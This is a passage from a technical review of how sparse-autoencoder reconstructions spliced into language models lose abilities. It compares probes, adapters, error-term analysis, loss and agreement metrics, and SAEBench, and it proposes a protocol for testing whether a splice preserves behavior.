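Part of the damage occurs because the later layers can't use information that is still in the reconstruction. Training small additions to those layers' weights closes 30% to 55% of the gap in loss between the original model and the one running on the reconstruction. But with the same method, Gemma-2-2B regained at most about a third of the accuracy it had lost on the MMLU benchmark. Nobody appears to have traced any specific lost ability to its cause.

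### Three explanations and three tests

Suppose a model can name the country a city is in, but fails when it runs on reconstructions. The dictionary may have dropped the information that identifies the city. The reconstruction may also still contain this information, but in a weaker form or along a different direction, so that the frozen later layers cannot use it correctly. Or the reconstruction may identify the city correctly but differ so much from a normal activation that the later layers do not process it correctly.

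A tester can train a new probe, a simple classifier, to predict the country from the reconstruction. The tester can also add back part of the error term, or retrain the later layers to work with reconstructions. The three explanations predict different results for these tests.

| Explanation | Fresh probe | Returning part of the error term | Retraining the later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The information is missing | Fails | Helps only if that part contains the information | Doesn't help |
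| The information is weaker or rotated | Succeeds | Helps if that part corrects the affected directions | Helps, even with a small change |
| The whole reconstruction is unfamiliar | Succeeds | Any large part helps | Helps |

Probes and retraining can't easily separate a rotated signal from an unfamiliar reconstruction, so telling them apart depends mostly on the error term. Real failures may also have several causes at once. If a signal shrinks to half its size, a probe can double its weights to compensate, but this also doubles any noise, so a badly weakened signal is effectively lost.

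Retraining the later layers is informative because, if the splice covers the residual stream at every position, they receive nothing about the text except the reconstructions. Any ability they recover must come from the reconstructions or from knowledge gained during retraining. A correct answer may still be a guess. If the feature for Lyon is missing but a feature for French cities is active, a retrained layer could learn to produce the answer "France" without information about which city the prompt mentioned.

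### Fresh probes for harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained new probes to test whether reconstructions preserve the information that a request is harmful. They used layer 20 activations from the chat version of Gemma-2-9B on 4,046 prompts for training, then tested the probes on similar prompts and on 3,850 prompts from other sources, some of which used new tricks to disguise harmful requests or make harmless ones look harmful.

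Probes on the original activations had an AUROC of at least 0.999, even on unfamiliar prompts. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Probes on reconstructions scored only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, where the share of wrongly ranked pairs rose from about one in 1,000 to about one in 20. Training the dictionary further on conversations only reduced the 0.048 drop to 0.039.

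Smith and colleagues conclude that the dictionary discards relevant information. This is plausible, but the probe may instead have learned a direction that worked on the training prompts and not on the unfamiliar ones. Training a second probe on reconstructions of some of the unfamiliar prompts would settle this. If it classified the rest almost perfectly, the reconstructions would have to contain the information. The experiment also measured only what a probe can detect, so it doesn't show whether the model itself would still refuse.

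A fresh probe has to use the whole reconstruction, because a rotation can spread information over several features. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) shows that a linear probe on the complete code, like a refitted readout, loses nothing when the code rotates, but a probe limited to single features can lose a lot. Suppose one number holds the signal s and another holds something unrelated, t. A 45-degree rotation turns them into (s + t)/√2 and (s − t)/√2. You can't recover s from either number alone, but adding them and dividing by √2 gives exactly s. Smith and colleagues' probes on a single feature couldn't fit even the training prompts, whereas probes on about 20 features could. A missing feature for harmful intent is therefore weak evidence that the reconstruction lacks the information.

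### Retraining the later layers

Chen and colleagues retrained models with low-rank adapters. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W + BA

If W has 2,304 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, B and A together have about 74,000 entries, while W has 5.3 million. Chen and colleagues trained such adapters on 15 million tokens to bring the spliced model's predictions closer to the original model's, leaving the dictionary unchanged. In the experiments that produced the 30% to 55% figure, they adapted only the layers after the dictionary, because changing earlier layers could have changed how many features were active.

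The adapters were still improving when training stopped, so more training might close more of the loss gap. They helped most with sparser and smaller dictionaries and in larger models. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because the gap was larger in those cases to begin with.

An adapter on the next layer alone achieved 88% of the improvement, so a single layer can correct most of the recoverable damage. One would expect this if the signal is weaker or rotated, but one layer might also be able to make an unfamiliar reconstruction more normal. The adapters brought the activations in later layers slightly closer to the original model's, which suggests that they partly restored the usual computation.

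The recovery on MMLU was smaller. The table gives Gemma-2-2B's accuracy with and without adapters.

| Activations | Without adapters | With adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.3% | 50.0% |
| Reconstructed | 44.2% | 45.8% |

The splice lowered the model's score by 5.1 points, and the adapters regained 1.6 of them, or 31%. The adapters also raised the score by 0.7 points when the model ran on its original activations, where there was nothing to recover. If the 1.6 points include the same general improvement, only 0.9 points, or 18% of the loss, are recovery. But the 0.7-point rise is little more than one standard error, so it may be due to chance.

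The reconstructions may still contain the information needed to earn the points that weren't recovered. The adapters' training objective is an average over tokens, so it gives little weight to anything that matters mainly on exam questions. Training the adapters on some exam questions and testing them on others would be a better diagnostic. This test would also need adapters trained for the original model and for a model with average activations in place of the reconstructions, to show how much an adapter can learn about the exam without help from the dictionary.

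Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, provides a cleaner test, which places a small correction directly after the dictionary and leaves the language model alone. The corrected reconstruction is

x̂ + UVx̂

where U and V are thin matrices like those in an adapter. The correction is a fixed formula applied to x̂, so it can't restore information that x̂ lacks. It can only make existing information easier for the later layers to use.

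This correction achieved about 60% of the improvement that Karvonen got by briefly retraining the dictionary to match the model's predictions. Across several dictionaries, that retraining closed 20% to 50% of the loss gap. If the dictionary in this test was typical, the correction alone closed 12% to 30% of the gap, and that share of the damage came from information that was present in the reconstruction but unreadable to the later layers.

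The fault also seems simple. A rank-2 change to the dictionary's weights gave more than half the benefit of fully retraining it. Adding the correction to an already retrained dictionary gave almost no further improvement, so both methods probably fix the same errors. Karvonen doesn't identify these errors, but one candidate is a small error along a dominant direction, like those Delisle and Tan found, because a low-rank change could fix it.

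Karvonen also retrained a dictionary to match the model's predictions, with no penalty for squared error. The loss was practically the same as with both objectives, but the squared error was much worse. A reconstruction can therefore be further from the original activation without noticeably raising the loss, so distance alone doesn't make it unreadable to the later layers.

### What the error term contains

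The error term contains whatever the dictionary dropped, along with corrections for anything the dictionary wrongly added. If the encoder activates a feature for the wrong city, the error term must cancel that feature and supply the right one.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) fitted a linear formula that predicts the error term from the original activation. They call the part it predicts linear error and the rest nonlinear error. The formula explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the dictionary. The later layers couldn't use the formula to repair a reconstruction, because it requires the original activation.

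Engels and colleagues then compared dictionaries of different sizes at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The figures below come from their fitted curves and are shares of the activations' total variance.

| Features in the dictionary | Total unexplained | Features not yet learned | Other linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31% | 12% | 6% | 12% |
| 1,048,576 | 22% | 3% | 6% | 12% |
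| Unlimited (extrapolated) | 19% | 0% | 6% | 12% |

A larger dictionary learns more of the missing features but leaves the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Engels and colleagues suggest that nonlinear error consists mostly of mistakes the dictionary introduces. In a test on artificial activations, they added noise to the reconstructions, and their estimate of introduced error correlated with the amount of noise at 0.90. They also trained a new dictionary on each part of the real error. The one for nonlinear error explained less variance and had features that were harder to interpret, as expected if that part contains fewer real features.

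If this interpretation is right, a larger dictionary may restore an ability that depends on a rare feature, but not one that fails because the reconstruction contains false information. The labels in the table are still hypotheses. Reconstructions from these dictionaries were about 10% shorter than the original activations, but this shrinkage doesn't account for all of the linear error.

Engels and colleagues also added back one part of the error at a time and measured how much of the loss gap closed. Each part helped roughly in proportion to its size, though linear error may have had a slightly larger effect. We would expect this result if the damage came from the reconstruction's overall unfamiliarity, but also if the dictionary had lost a little information in many directions. They measured average loss, so a small part of the error could still be crucial for one task.

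To find such a piece, a tester could return the error only along the direction u that a probe uses to read the country from the original activations:

x̂ + (u · e)u

Here u has length 1. If the model names the right country again when the error along u is returned, but not when an equal amount of error is returned in other directions, the problem lies in the signal along u. A new probe on the unmodified reconstruction would help show whether that signal was missing or only distorted.

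The evidence that reconstructions are unusually strange inputs for the later layers has weakened. In GPT-2 small, dictionary errors did more damage than random errors of the same length. But Engels and colleagues cite two follow-up experiments in which they did about as much damage as errors of the same length that pointed from one real activation towards another. This removes the main reason to suspect that reconstructions are unusually strange in GPT-2 small, but doesn't rule it out in other models.

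### Keeping the error term in the explanation

*Sparse Feature Circuits* treats error terms as parts of the model alongside the features. The method looks for a circuit, a small set of these parts that together produce a behavior. To check a circuit, the researchers replace everything outside it with average values and measure

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything averaged) / (full model's score − score with everything averaged)

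In Pythia-70M, circuits with fewer than 100 parts reproduced most of the model's performance on sentences where the verb has to agree with its subject, such as "The secretaries near the cars have". Circuits made of individual neurons needed about 1,500 neurons to reproduce half of it.

The error terms in the residual stream were essential to this result. Removing them severely disrupted the model, while removing the errors at attention and MLP outputs did less harm. *RelP* (2025) found the same pattern with a different way of selecting the parts. But the error terms alone were not enough for the task, since removing a few features eliminated the model's performance even with every error term in place.

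These error terms accounted for only 1% to 15% of the activations' variance. The test used early dictionaries throughout a very small model, so a single modern dictionary would probably do less damage.

Keeping the error terms preserves the behavior but leaves part of it unexplained. Karvonen points out that an error term is often among the largest contributors to the result and may hide crucial information.

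### What a lost ability means for explanations

Researchers disagree about how far these failures undermine explanations based on dictionaries. The pessimistic view is that dictionaries miss much of the model. A language model may contain a vast number of small mechanisms, most of which matter on only a few tokens. A dictionary that captured a tenth of them could still preserve most of the common predictions and raise the loss by only a fraction of a nat. In a larger model, the same output KL might even correspond to more missing structure, because a smaller share of the model's mechanisms would be enough for ordinary text.

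*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained dictionaries on artificial activations built from known features. The dictionaries explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. One of the four designs tested was an exception, and real models may have a different structure. Dictionaries trained on real models do leave large errors, however, and these can be hard to remove. When Delisle and Tan handled the dominant direction separately, the error outside it fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models they tested.

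The pessimistic argument is weaker as an estimate of how much is missing. Karvonen's results show that a simple distortion can cause a substantial part of the loss gap and can be corrected without new features. Unexplained variance isn't a reliable measure either, since Poduval and colleagues' dictionaries left more variance unexplained than ordinary ones but did less damage. A loss gap could come from a dictionary that lacks most of the model's mechanisms or from one that has most of them but distorts their signals.

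Smith and colleagues argue that an incomplete dictionary can still be useful, since a decent approximation may be good enough for finding the cause of a strange failure or detecting deception. Marks, the lead author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, doubts that exhaustive, highly accurate explanations would be much more valuable than rough ones, and thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough versions should already be useful. But Marks agrees that people who hoped for a complete account of a model have good reason to be disappointed.

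Some evidence supports this reply. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses relied heavily on gender because its training data contained only male professors and female nurses. The researchers examined the 67 features in its circuit and removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to the profession. Accuracy on a balanced set of biographies rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. For this to work, the dictionary had to contain the features for gender, but it didn't have to be complete.

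Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words also works well on this task. Smith and colleagues used their dictionary to find that only the harmless prompts in their data contained questions, a flaw that would have misled any probe, but they think simpler methods could have found it too. Ordinary probes also beat the dictionary at recognizing harmful requests. So dictionaries can be useful without being complete, but there is less evidence that they do things other methods can't.

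Marks also objects to treating those probe results as evidence that dictionaries are incomplete, because a probe that uses only a few features might not work on unfamiliar prompts even with a perfect dictionary. This is a good objection to the tests with a few features, but it doesn't explain why probes on the whole reconstruction also did worse.

Some changes in a model's output only swap one interchangeable word for another and don't need an explanation. Average loss counts these changes too, which is a fair criticism of it. But a wrong answer to a factual question or a missing refusal can't be dismissed this way, because the researcher wanted to explain that behavior. Deciding in advance which changes are unimportant can also be risky, since a behavior that appears on very few inputs may be the one that matters.

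A lost ability therefore undermines some claims more than others. Suppose a model stops refusing harmful requests when researchers remove a feature that is active on those requests but keep the error term. This is good evidence that the feature contributes to refusal, even if the model can't refuse when it runs on reconstructions alone. But the active features may not fully explain the refusal, because the error term may also contribute. If a small correction to the reconstruction restores the refusals, the features probably contain most of what the model needs, and an explanation based on them may be nearly complete. If no correction works and a newly trained probe also fails, the researchers need a better dictionary before they can explain the refusal from its features.

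## How should behavior tests and loss metrics be used together?

Loss metrics are best for comparing dictionaries and noticing damage anywhere in a text, while behavior tests are best for deciding whether a particular ability survived. Behavior tests should compare the original and spliced models' answers item by item, because a spliced model can match the original's accuracy and still answer many questions differently.

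### Equal accuracy with different answers

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. After the splice, it gets 60 of those questions wrong and 40 of the other 300 right. Accuracy falls only 2 points, from 70% to 68%, but 100 answers (10%) have flipped.

Agreement between the two models' answers is then at most 90%. It may be lower, because a model can also switch from one wrong option to another, which doesn't count as a flip. If that happened on 30 questions, agreement would be 87%.

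Comparing item by item also makes the result more precise. If b answers turn wrong and c turn right out of n, the standard error of the change in accuracy is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

In the example, the paired standard error is 1.0 percentage point, so the 95% interval for the change runs from about −4 to 0. Someone who knew only the two accuracies would have to treat them as independent samples, which would give a standard error of 2.1 points. Matching the paired precision would then take more than four times as many questions.

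Comparing two accuracies also reveals little about how many answers changed. For example, Gemma-2-2B's MMLU scores with and without a dictionary are compatible with any flip rate from 5.1% to 93.5%.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* separates capability metrics, such as accuracy and perplexity, which measure how good a model is, from distance metrics, such as flips and KL divergence, which measure how much it differs from the original. By this division, the loss gap and retention are capability metrics, while output KL and agreement are distance metrics. Someone who wants to explain the original model needs a distance metric, and flips are as easy to calculate as accuracy. KL correlated well with flips in the compressed models tested, but the paper calculated KL on the tokens of the answer options, not on general text.

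### Total variation as a guide to changed choices

Total variation is another distance metric, and it may predict changed choices better than KL does. At each position it is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities:

total variation = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) tested 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models. The share of positions where the most likely token changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05.

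Mean KL predicts the share of changed choices less well than total variation does, because changed choices follow the square root of the KL at each token, and mean KL is averaged before the root is taken. Suppose one splice causes a KL of 0.04 nats at every token, and another causes 0.16 nats at a quarter of the tokens and none elsewhere. Both have a mean KL of 0.04 nats, but the average square root is 0.2 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so the first should change about twice as many choices. In tests of compression methods on different models and texts, when two methods' rates of changed choices differed by at least 10%, ranking by mean KL put the pair in the wrong order 11% of the time, compared with 1% for total variation.

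The ratio also held up in tests with preregistered predictions. On a new collection of code, it held for all eight models, while each of three predictions about KL failed for at least half of them. In a second test, 37 of 38 compressed models stayed within the expected range, though the ratio fell below one on code for two models. A tester would still have to check the ratio on spliced models, but this takes almost no extra computation because total variation uses the same probabilities as KL.

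### A reconstruction with lower loss than the original

In an unusual result from October, splicing in a dictionary improved the model's loss. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, trained a dictionary on activations from several layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each token, they used the gradient to choose the layer whose activation mattered most for the next prediction, and replaced the activation with its dictionary reconstruction only at that layer. They compared this method with an ordinary TopK dictionary at one layer and with RouteSAE, an earlier method that also chooses a layer for each token.

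| Dictionary | Loss gap (nats) | Output KL as reported |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | +0.10 | 109 |
| RouteSAE | +0.11 | 83 |
| ScopeSAE | −0.20 | 495 |
| ScopeSAE, decoder retrained to reduce KL | +0.07 | 98 |

The KL values are probably sums over sequences of 512 tokens, because the training code calculates KL that way. If so, the KL per token is about 0.97 nats for ScopeSAE and about 0.21 nats for TopK.

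ScopeSAE has the best loss gap of any dictionary in the table but by far the worst KL. Its loss recovered is 1.03, although Karvonen and colleagues' SAEBench documentation gives the range of that score as 0 to 1. The score reached 1.33 for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

The method uses the true next token to choose the layer, which could give it an unfair advantage. Zeng and colleagues checked this by using the model's own most likely token instead, and the loss still fell by 0.21 nats. They attribute the improvement to the dictionary dropping parts of the activation that interfere with the prediction. When they added back only the part of the error term perpendicular to the gradient, the loss rose by 0.33 nats, although a gradient estimate would predict no change.

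The improvement came entirely from tokens the original model already predicted correctly. The loss fell by 0.44 nats on those tokens and rose by 0.14 on the rest. The splice mostly made the model more confident in choices it would have made anyway, which can lower the loss without correcting any answers. Zeng and colleagues report no task scores for the unedited splice, so it isn't known whether the model also got better at anything else.

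The ScopeSAE splice predicts web text better than the original model does, but that doesn't make it faithful to the original. On text the original model wrote, the expected loss gap equals the output KL, so the splice would raise the loss by almost 1 nat if the KL there is similar to the KL on web text. Zeng and colleagues interpret the high KL as a sign of sharper predictions rather than corruption. They may be right, but sharper predictions are still a change from the original. When they retrained the decoder to match the original's predictions, the improvement in loss disappeared.

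This matters most for explaining mistakes. Suppose the original model outputs that Lyon is in Belgium and the spliced model outputs France. The splice improves the score, but the features that produce "France" can't fully explain why the original produced "Belgium". A negative loss gap should therefore count as a deviation from the original, as a positive one does.

### A stable score with changed outputs

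*Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues, 2026) reports both a task score and agreement for the same splice. The paper studies how different kinds of prompts change the chat version of Gemma 2 2B when it labels online comments as toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting or attacking an identity. A comment can have several labels or none. The task score, F1, measures the overlap between the model's labels and the true ones on a scale from 0 to 1.

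Before using Gemma Scope dictionaries in their analysis, researchers in one study tested them on 500 comments, replacing one activation per comment with its reconstruction. F1 changed by at most 0.014. Agreement between the outputs with and without the replacement, averaged over ten layers, ranged from 0.873 to 0.975 depending on the kind of prompt. For the kind of prompt with the lowest agreement, about 64 of the 500 outputs changed, with little change in F1.

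Some of these changes may be harmless, such as the same labels in a different order. Others may have improved one comment's labels and worsened another's. Only a list of the changed outputs would show which changes were harmless. Aleksandrov and colleagues replaced a single activation, so a splice at every token would probably change more outputs.

Even good agreement in the model's output did not guarantee that the dictionary captured the quantity being studied, the difference between the model's activations under two prompts. At the last layer, the reconstructions captured only 42% to 62% of that difference, measured by squared size. In some early layers, the error was larger than the difference. Testers should therefore check the quantity being explained as well as the model's output.

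### What each kind of measure can show

Loss and KL take little compute to measure, and they can detect small differences because every token provides data. Karvonen and colleagues measure loss recovered on 3,200 sequences of 128 tokens, or about 410,000 tokens. If the splice's effect on the loss varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, and the tokens are roughly independent, the standard error of the loss gap is below 0.001 nats. No set of exam questions of practical size can detect such small differences between two dictionaries. Loss and KL also cover kinds of text for which nobody has written a test.

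Behavior tests are noisier and much narrower than loss metrics. A good MMLU score is no evidence that refusals survive, and the result can depend on prompt wording and the scoring rule. But researchers can use a behavior test to see what was lost, which they can't do with a loss value in nats.

When behavior tests and loss metrics disagree, it usually helps to measure KL on the task's answer tokens. If the model fails a task even though KL is small on general text, a large KL on the answer tokens means the damage didn't show up in the general average. If KL is small there too, the original model's margins were probably narrow, and the splice changed answers that were nearly tied. If KL is large but the model passes, the questions may be too easy, and harder ones with narrower margins would be a better test.

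### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues used to compare more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs, measures loss recovered but doesn't score an unedited spliced model on any task. Its other metrics include how well single features detect known concepts, how often one feature takes over part of another's role, and how well a language model can describe what activates a feature.

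Two other metrics measure whether removing a few features changes one concept without changing others. They apply simple classifiers to activations computed in advance, so the language model never runs on the edited activations.

The last two tests do run the language model, but only with edited features. One is the RAVEL test on cities and Nobel Prize winners. The other suppresses features linked to dangerous biology and checks that the model loses that knowledge but still answers questions from four unrelated MMLU subjects. This second test uses only questions that the original model answers correctly whatever the order of the options. The original model probably has wide margins on these questions, so its answers to them would be among the last to change under a splice.

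The biology test takes about 10 minutes per dictionary on a consumer graphics card, after half an hour of preparation, and RAVEL takes about 45 minutes. Running either test without the edits would therefore take little time, and the biology test could include questions that the original model answers less reliably.

SAEBench shows that loss recovered is a poor guide to its other metrics. Matryoshka dictionaries, which learn broad and specific features together, recovered slightly less of the loss than the best designs but did best on five of the eight metrics. These results measure feature quality, though, and don't show that the model performs better when it runs on Matryoshka reconstructions.

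### A certificate based on loss

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, propose a mathematical certificate that a reconstruction preserves the model's predictions. It is an upper bound on the original model's loss, calculated by way of the spliced model:

original loss ≤ spliced loss + average loss difference + Δη

The spliced loss is the loss of a model restricted to features found in a separate sample of text. The average loss difference is the absolute difference between the original and spliced models' losses on each 32-token sequence, averaged over sequences. In the last term, η is the share of test inputs that need a feature missing from the sample, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. Δ is finite because each prediction is an equal mix of the model's output and a uniform distribution. A further margin covers sampling error and shrinks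 as the amount of test text grows.

For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the three terms are 6.206, 0.915 and 0.049 bits (a bit is about 0.69 nats), which total 7.17 bits. With 10,000 test sequences, the margin adds 0.75 bits. The original model's actual loss is 5.3 bits.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative if it is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, which is 16.97 bits for Llama. By this standard, they certified one dictionary each for GPT-2 small and Gemma-2B, and four of the eight layers they tested in Llama-3-8B. With enough test text, a layer in the table can pass if the sum in the second column is below 16.97. The last three columns give retention on benchmarks of everyday reasoning, calculated from their accuracies.

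| Layer | Sum of the three terms (bits) | Output KL (bits) | Same most likely token | WinoGrande | PIQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 19.32 | 7.70 | 15% | 13% | 1% | 15% |
| 16 | 17.05 | 5.93 | 18% | 30% | 32% | 40% |
| 20 | 12.52 | 3.87 | 36% | 29% | 44% | 50% |
| 24 | 10.72 | 2.96 | 47% | 71% | 78% | 76% |
| 28 | 10.55 | 3.06 | 50% | 45% | 86% | 81% |
| 30 | 7.17 | 1.11 | 67% | 58% | 86% | 86% |

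The certificate broadly tracks task performance, since later layers have lower sums and mostly better task scores, but it is much less useful as a pass-fail test. Layer 20 passes, even though the spliced model chose the same token as the original only 36% of the time and lost at least half of its above-chance score on every benchmark. Layer 16 fails, but its WinoGrande score is within 0.1 points of layer 20's. With its certified dictionary, Gemma-2B kept 69% of its above-chance score on HellaSwag, while Chen and colleagues' Gemma 2 models kept 86% to 92%.

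Uniform guessing is too weak a standard. Suppose the sample of text contains every feature the test needs, and the splice raises the loss on every sequence. If the spliced loss is L, the three terms add up to L + (L − 5.3), which is below 16.97 for any L up to about 11.1 bits. The spliced model could then pass even if, after the mixing, the typical probability it gives the correct token is 57 times lower than the original's. Layer 16 nearly passed with a spliced loss of 10.7 bits, and failed only because 5% of the test inputs needed a missing feature. With a slightly larger sample, it would probably have passed, even though the splice changes the most likely token more than four times out of five.

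Even a tight certificate of this kind would cover only average loss on web text, so it could not guarantee that the model keeps a rare ability. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal limit their claim to predictive loss and point out that one can bound the original model's loss more tightly without a dictionary. The second term may be the most useful part for other testers. It uses absolute differences, so an improvement on one sequence can't cancel damage on another, although cancellation within a sequence is still possible.

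Reconstruction at these layers was also unusually bad, so the retention figures are a poor guide to dictionaries in general. The Llama dictionaries were trained with 192 active features per token, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal allowed only 64. Chen and colleagues measured a loss of 2.60 nats, or 3.75 bits, with a different dictionary at layer 16 of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B.

A tester can get a more direct guarantee about a particular ability by measuring how often two models give the same answer. If they agree on 90% of 1,000 randomly chosen questions, the same kind of statistical bound gives 95% confidence that they agree on at least 86% of all such questions. Accuracy can't change by more than the share of answers that differ, so with the same confidence, it changes by at most 14 points.

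### A protocol for testing a splice

Before running the spliced model, the tester should choose the tasks, prompts and scoring rules, as well as the largest drop that would still count as keeping the ability. That drop serves as the margin in a noninferiority test, a method from medicine for showing that a new treatment is not worse than an old one by more than a fixed amount. The ability counts as preserved only if the 95% interval for the change excludes drops as large as the margin or larger. In the example with 100 flips, the interval of −4 to 0 passes with a margin of 5 points and fails with a margin of 3. Deshpande used such a test for output KL, and it would suit task scores just as well.

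Finding no significant difference is much weaker evidence, because a small test rarely finds one. With 50 questions and a 10% flip rate, even a true drop of 5 points would usually go undetected.

The number of questions needed is about 7.8 times the flip rate divided by the square of the margin, if a splice that does not change accuracy is to have an 80% chance of passing.

| Margin (points) | Questions needed, 2% flips | Questions needed, 10% flips |
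|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63 | 314 |
| 2 | 392 | 1,960 |
| 1 | 1,568 | 7,840 |

The right margin depends on the purpose. To compare models within a family, the margin should be well below the difference between neighboring sizes. On MMLU, the original Gemma-2-27B is only 2.1 points ahead of the 9B model, so the spliced 27B model could lose that whole advantage and still be within a 5-point margin.

A spliced model can pass such a test on accuracy even if many of its answers flip, so the tester should also set a minimum for how often it agrees with the original. One way to choose that minimum is to measure how often the original model agrees with itself after a change that shouldn't matter, such as rewording the question. If a splice changes 10% of the original's answers, that is close to normal variation when rewording changes 8%, but unusual when rewording changes only 1%.

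After the run, the tester should publish the answers to every item, or at least count the answers that changed from right to wrong, from wrong to right, and from one wrong answer to another. Others can then check whether the newly wrong answers cluster in one subject or among rare facts. The tester should also report the results of every task, because reporting only the successes would defeat the purpose of choosing the tasks in advance.

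At least one task should require the model to write its own answer with the splice active throughout. Refusal tests should include harmless requests and use more than one automatic judge, and a person should read a sample of the replies.

The report needs enough detail for someone else to repeat the splice, including the layer and site, the token positions, the treatment of the first token, and whether the error term was left out. L0 should be measured on the test prompts, since it can differ from its value on the training text. The table of task scores should also include loss gap, output KL and total variation, each measured both on general text and on the tasks' answer tokens.

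Three controls make the scores easier to interpret. The first replaces the activation with its average over many texts. If the model still does the task, it doesn't depend much on that site, so a good score with the reconstruction means little.

The second replaces the dictionary's error with a random one of the same length, as in the GPT-2 small experiments. If the random error does less harm, the tester can enlarge it until its output KL on general text matches the splice's. If the splice still harms a task more than this noise does, the task depends on something the dictionary reconstructs especially badly.

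The third control is a smaller, unmodified model with the same loss as the spliced one. Both should come from the same family, because losses are hard to compare across tokenizers. Delisle and Tan's measurements include a suitable pair. With a dictionary in place, Pythia-6.9B had a loss of 3.21 nats, close to the 3.19 of the unmodified Pythia-1.4B on the same text. If the spliced 6.9B model recalled fewer facts than the 1.4B model, the splice would have damaged recall more than its loss suggests. If it recalled more, the larger model would have kept some of its advantage despite the increase in loss.
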